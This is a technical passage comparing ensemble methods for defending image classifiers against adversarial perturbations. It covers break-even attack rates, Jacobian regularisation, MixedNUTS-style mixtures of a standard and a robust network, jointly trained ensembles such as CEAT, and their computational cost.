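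These rates are too favourable, because $G$ comes from patterns that Co and colleagues computed on single networks. If a pattern computed on the whole ensemble cut its accuracy to 10%, the gain over IN would shrink to 2.5 points, and the break-even rate would be about 4% for soft voting and 54% for hard voting. If the ensemble's accuracy fell to IN's 7.5%, hard voting would bring no net gain in accuracy at any attack rate. Soft voting is the safer choice while the true value of $G$ is unknown, because it loses little clean accuracy.

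A low break-even rate also doesn't show how large the benefit is. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, universal adversarial training lowered a single CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 82.6 points. Its break-even rate was therefore 2%, higher than soft voting's 0.85%. But with 10% of inputs attacked, the trained network would gain 6.7 points of overall accuracy and the soft vote only 1.2. The datasets and limits differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

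The formula weights all errors equally. If an error under attack is $k$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, perhaps because an attacker chooses when it happens, $G$ is multiplied by $k$. With $k = 10$, hard voting's break-even rate against IN falls from 23% to about 3%.

Abstentions can change the result even more. IN gives a wrong label on 23.87% of clean images. Hard voting fails to give the right label on 26.76%, but some of these failures are abstentions, which may be less harmful than wrong labels. If an abstention counts as a twentieth of a wrong label and hard voting abstains on $x$% of clean images, its weighted error rate is $(26.76 - 0.95x)$%. This is below IN's error rate once $x$ exceeds 3.04. With 1,000 classes and a member as weak as SIN, the ensemble could well abstain that often, and its weighted error rate would then be lower than IN's even without attacks. A fair comparison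 would let IN abstain too, on the images where its confidence is lowest.

### Jacobian Ensembles: a penalty combined with averaging

The regularised ensembles that Co and colleagues tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST combine averaging with Jacobian regularisation, and the two affect clean accuracy differently. For a batch of $B$ images, the training loss with the penalty is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|J(x_i)\|_F^2$$

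where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $J(x_i)$ is the network's Jacobian at image $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For a small perturbation, the logits change by roughly $J(x)\,\delta$, and the length of this change is at most $\|J(x)\|_F\,\|\delta\|_2$. A smaller Jacobian therefore limits what any small pattern can do, universal or not. But a network also needs steep slopes to separate classes that look alike, so too strong a penalty makes it confuse them on clean images.

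This loss is much clearer on Fashion-MNIST, where a shirt and a coat can differ by a few pixels, than on MNIST. The table applies the break-even formula to the accuracies already given for the best setting of each kind.

| Compared with one ordinary network | MNIST: L | MNIST: G | MNIST: break-even (%) | Fashion-MNIST: L | Fashion-MNIST: G | Fashion-MNIST: break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
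| Ordinary ensemble | 1.0 | 10.9 | 8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | none |
| One regularised network | 0.7 | 42.3 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 19.1 | 38 |
| Regularised ensemble | 1.3 | 50.9 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 31.1 | 18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary ensemble gains clean accuracy, so it has no break-even rate, but it adds almost no protection. The penalty alone breaks even only when attackers reach 38% of inputs, and combining it with averaging halves that rate.

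However, the single regularised network had a penalty of $\lambda = 0.10$, while the regularised ensemble, nine networks combined by bagging, had $\lambda = 0.05$, so the weaker penalty may explain some of the recovery. Co and colleagues also list an ensemble with $\lambda = 0.10$, made of nine snapshots (copies saved at different points of a single training run). It scored 83.2% on clean images and 42.4% under attack, about 4 and 11 points above the single network with the same penalty, so averaging accounts for most of the gain.

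On both datasets, every model that Co and colleagues list among their best with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ or $0.10$ has lower clean accuracy than the ordinary network. These figures don't support their statement that a small penalty, with $\lambda$ up to 0.1, improves clean accuracy. They also picked the best models by the mean of clean and attacked accuracy, which in effect assumes that half of all inputs are attacked. An operator who expects attacks on 5% of inputs should choose a much weaker penalty than these models have.

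### Testing the independence assumption

Co and colleagues' theorem about averaging also covers members with unequal weights. If the weights $c_i$ are positive and add up to 1, each entry of the ensemble's Jacobian has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i c_i^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single member. The variance is smallest when all weights are equal, so plain averaging is best, provided the members are independent.

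Members that learned the same task from the same images are probably correlated. If each of $M$ members has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their plain average is $\sigma^2(1+(M-1)\rho)/M$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The table shows how soon extra members stop helping.

| Correlation ρ | Share of σ² left with 3 members | With 9 members | With unlimited members |
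|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.25, nine members are worth only three independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than four.

The published results allow a rough check. On MNIST with $\lambda = 0.5$, an ensemble of three snapshots kept 82.8% accuracy under attack and an ensemble of nine kept 82.3%. If the members were independent, going from three to nine would have cut the random part of the Jacobian to a third of its size, which should have improved robustness somewhat. On Fashion-MNIST with $\lambda = 0.05$, going from six bagged networks to nine added 0.2 points. Both results are consistent with members sharing most of their sensitivity. They don't show whether this comes from a high correlation or a large shared average $\mu$, neither of which can be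 removed by adding more members.

Stronger penalties may make this worse, since smoother members tend to share more weaknesses. The norm is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because dividing all of a network's logits by ten divides its Jacobian by ten without changing any label. Robustness depends on the size of the Jacobian relative to the gaps between the logits, and when members disagree, averaging can shrink those gaps as well as the Jacobian.

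### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another way to keep clean accuracy is to give the two members different jobs. One is an ordinary network with high clean accuracy and no robustness, and the other is adversarially trained. Bai and colleagues' mixed classifier is a soft vote between the two with unequal weights:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(c\mid x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(c\mid x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(c\mid x)$$

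A weight above one half is a risk in an ensemble of equals, but here the robust network needs to be able to overrule its partner. Suppose the attacker controls the standard network completely and makes it certain of a wrong class. This pulls the mixture towards the wrong class by at most $1-\alpha$. If the robust network still puts the true class ahead of every other by a margin $m$, it pulls the other way by at least $\alpha m$. The mixture therefore keeps the right label whenever

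$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The robust network must be completely certain when $\alpha = 0.5$, but a margin of one third is enough when $\alpha = 0.75$. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the standard network behaves, so a stronger attack on that network can't break it. It does require averaging probabilities, because a fooled standard network could outweigh any margin in a sum of logits. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) also compared several ways of mixing in experiments and found that using probabilities gave the best balance between clean and robust accuracy.

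The robust network's confidence decides whether one value of $\alpha$ can serve both clean and attacked images. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap between the top two probabilities in the four cases that matter:

| | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Standard network, right on clean images | 0.982 |
| Robust network, wrong on clean images | 0.434 |
| Standard network, wrong under AutoAttack | 0.986 |
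| Robust network, right under AutoAttack | 0.774 |

When only the standard network gets a clean image right, and both networks have average gaps between the same two classes, the mixture is right if $(1-\alpha)\times 0.982$ exceeds $\alpha\times 0.434$, which requires $\alpha$ below 0.69. For an attacked image that only the robust network gets right, $\alpha\times 0.774$ has to exceed $(1-\alpha)\times 0.986$, which requires $\alpha$ above 0.56. Any value between these limits gets both typical cases right. If the robust network were as confident in its clean mistakes as in its correct answers under attack, the two limits would nearly coincide at about 0.56.

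*MixedNUTS* widens the window by reshaping the robust network's confidence, without any further training. The standard network's temperature is set to zero, so it gives all its probability to its top class. The robust network's logits go through these steps before the softmax:

1. Rescale the logits of each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Add a constant, negative in all three experiments, and push values below a threshold towards zero.
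3. Raise the size of each value to a power greater than one, keep its sign, and multiply by a constant.

The transformation increases the robust network's large margins and shrinks its small ones. To choose the three constants and $\alpha$, Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once and save its outputs, then try 512 combinations of the constants. For each combination, they set the margin threshold so that about 98.5% of the correct answers under attack stay above it (99% on ImageNet). They keep the combination that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above the threshold. In the resulting mixture, the robust network determines the prediction when its margin is large enough, and otherwise the standard network usually does.

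The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column is calculated from the others by applying the break-even formula once against each member.

| Dataset | Standard network (%) | Robust network (%) | Mixture (%) | Attack rates at which the mixture beats both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 4.5% to 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 17% to 90% |
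| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 7% to 71% |

The mixture recovers about half of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets, but reduces robustness by about a point. When attacks are rarer than the lower end of the range, the standard network alone labels more inputs correctly than the mixture does, although an operator who fears rare but serious errors may still prefer the mixture.

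A temperature of zero hides the standard network's gradients, so Bai and colleagues attacked a smooth stand-in and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the real mixture. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% when their attack went through the reshaping steps directly and 41.80% when it mostly bypassed them. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack then found no further errors, which suggests that the measured robustness is real. All these tests used per-input attacks, and the robust network may fail at the larger limits usual for universal perturbations.

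The earlier method, adaptive smoothing, lets $\alpha$ vary from image to image. A third network uses the internal features of the other two to estimate whether the image has been attacked. On CIFAR-100 this gave 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack, which is two points more clean accuracy than *MixedNUTS* and three points less robustness with the same two members. A fixed $\alpha$ is easier to trust, because the third network can itself be attacked. In a test with a weaker robust member, training the third network on a simple attack gave 40.0% accuracy against that attack but only 23.5% against AutoAttack, while the robust member alone kept 37.0%. Training the third network on stronger attacks raised the AutoAttack accuracy to 32.9%.

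Nobody seems to have tried a mixture of texture-biased and shape-biased members. Applying the approach would probably mean pairing IN with a network trained to resist universal perturbations. SIN would be a poor substitute for that network because the universal perturbation computed for it fools it on 92% of images.

### Adversarially trained ensembles and one larger network

An ensemble of three networks takes about three times as much computation as one of them, so it should beat a single network of the same total size. Grefenstette and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255. Their larger network had wider layers, which gave it about as many weights as two of the smaller ones.

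| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after 500 PGD steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 84 | 44 |
| One network of double size | 85 | 47 |
| Two networks trained separately, then averaged | not reported | 47 |
| Two networks trained together | 87 | 52 |

Averaging two separately trained networks gave no more robustness than doubling the size of one. Training the two together added five points of robustness at the same size and two points of clean accuracy. In joint training, both the attack and the loss use only the averaged output. One network can therefore misclassify an image as long as the average is still correct, which is why the members of the four-network ensemble were so weak individually. Four networks trained together reached 88% clean accuracy, but after 20 attack steps they were no more robust than two.

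The experiment also showed that a short attack can overstate robustness. Two ordinary networks, averaged without any adversarial training, kept 38% accuracy after 20 attack steps but only 2% after 500.

*MixedNUTS* includes a similar check. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network to match the mixture's number of weights and computation, and it did no better than the original small one. They suspect the training schedule didn't suit the larger network. Neither group tuned its large network much, so both comparisons probably favor the ensemble somewhat.

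More recent work trains the members to help each other explicitly. In CEAT, the method that Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, propose, three members train on attacks against their average, and each pays extra attention to images on which the other two disagree. Those images lie near the ensemble's decision boundary, where the third member can tip the result. For member $a$, the extra loss on an attacked image $\tilde x$ is

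$$e^{\,\mu\,|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\;\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that members $b$ and $c$ give the true class. The second factor penalises member $a$ for changing its output under attack, and the first raises the penalty when $b$ and $c$ differ. A similar term with its own weight, $\lambda$, covers clean images.

| Three ResNet-20 members, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
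|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19 | 36.05 |
| GAL | 79.64 | 34.70 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 | 44.27 |
| FASTEN | 81.21 | 47.71 |
| CEAT, weighted towards clean images | 89.14 | 46.74 |
| CEAT, weighted towards attacked images | 85.74 | 51.75 |

All the methods in this comparison, including ADP and GAL, train on attacked images, which is why their accuracy doesn't collapse as it does for the ordinary versions. FASTEN is another ensemble method, from 2023. The first CEAT setting is 3.40 points more accurate than the second on clean images and 5.01 points less accurate under attack, so it labels more inputs correctly as long as fewer than about 40% of them are attacked. That makes it the better choice for most uses.

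Li and colleagues don't compare CEAT with a single network that uses the same amount of computation, so we don't know which would do better. ResNet-20 is a very small network, and the large single network in *MixedNUTS* reaches 93.27% and 71.07% on the same dataset. That network needs far more computation, so this comparison isn't fair either, but a builder with plenty of computing power should start with one strong robust network and then test whether adding members improves it.

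A fourth ResNet-20 raised CEAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to 53.16% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.74% to 85.14%, for a third more computation. Using three networks of different depths gave 52.77% and 84.87%. (Two of the rival methods have identical scores in the three-member and four-member tests, which looks like a copying error, so those comparisons deserve less trust.)

### What voting costs to run

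An ensemble can need little extra computation if one member is much smaller than the other. In *MixedNUTS*, the standard network for CIFAR-10 needs 30 billion operations per image and the robust one 121 billion, so the mixture needs only 25% more than the robust network alone. On ImageNet the two are about the same size, and the computation doubles. Running the members in parallel keeps the delay close to that of the slowest one, but it needs more hardware, and all the weights have to stay in memory.

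In a hard vote among three members, the third can be skipped when the first two agree, because it can't change the result. If IN and SIN+IN run first and agree on 75% of clean images, the ensemble runs 2.25 members per image on average instead of 3 and gives the same labels. In soft voting, the third member can shift the summed probabilities by at most 1 in favour of any rival class, so it can be skipped if the first two already put one class ahead of every other by more than 1. *MixedNUTS* can skip the standard network whenever the robust one's margin reaches the threshold.

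These savings disappear during an attack. A pattern that makes the first two members disagree forces the third to run on nearly every image, so the operator still needs hardware for the full load. An attacker who can time the responses can also use the extra delay to learn which patterns cause disagreement.

Distillation trains one new network to imitate the members, so only that network has to run. Bai and colleagues report that another group did this with a standard and a robust network and got impressive results, but that the training takes a long time. The new network would also need to be tested with attacks designed against it, because the mixture's margin guarantee doesn't carry over to a network that imitates it.
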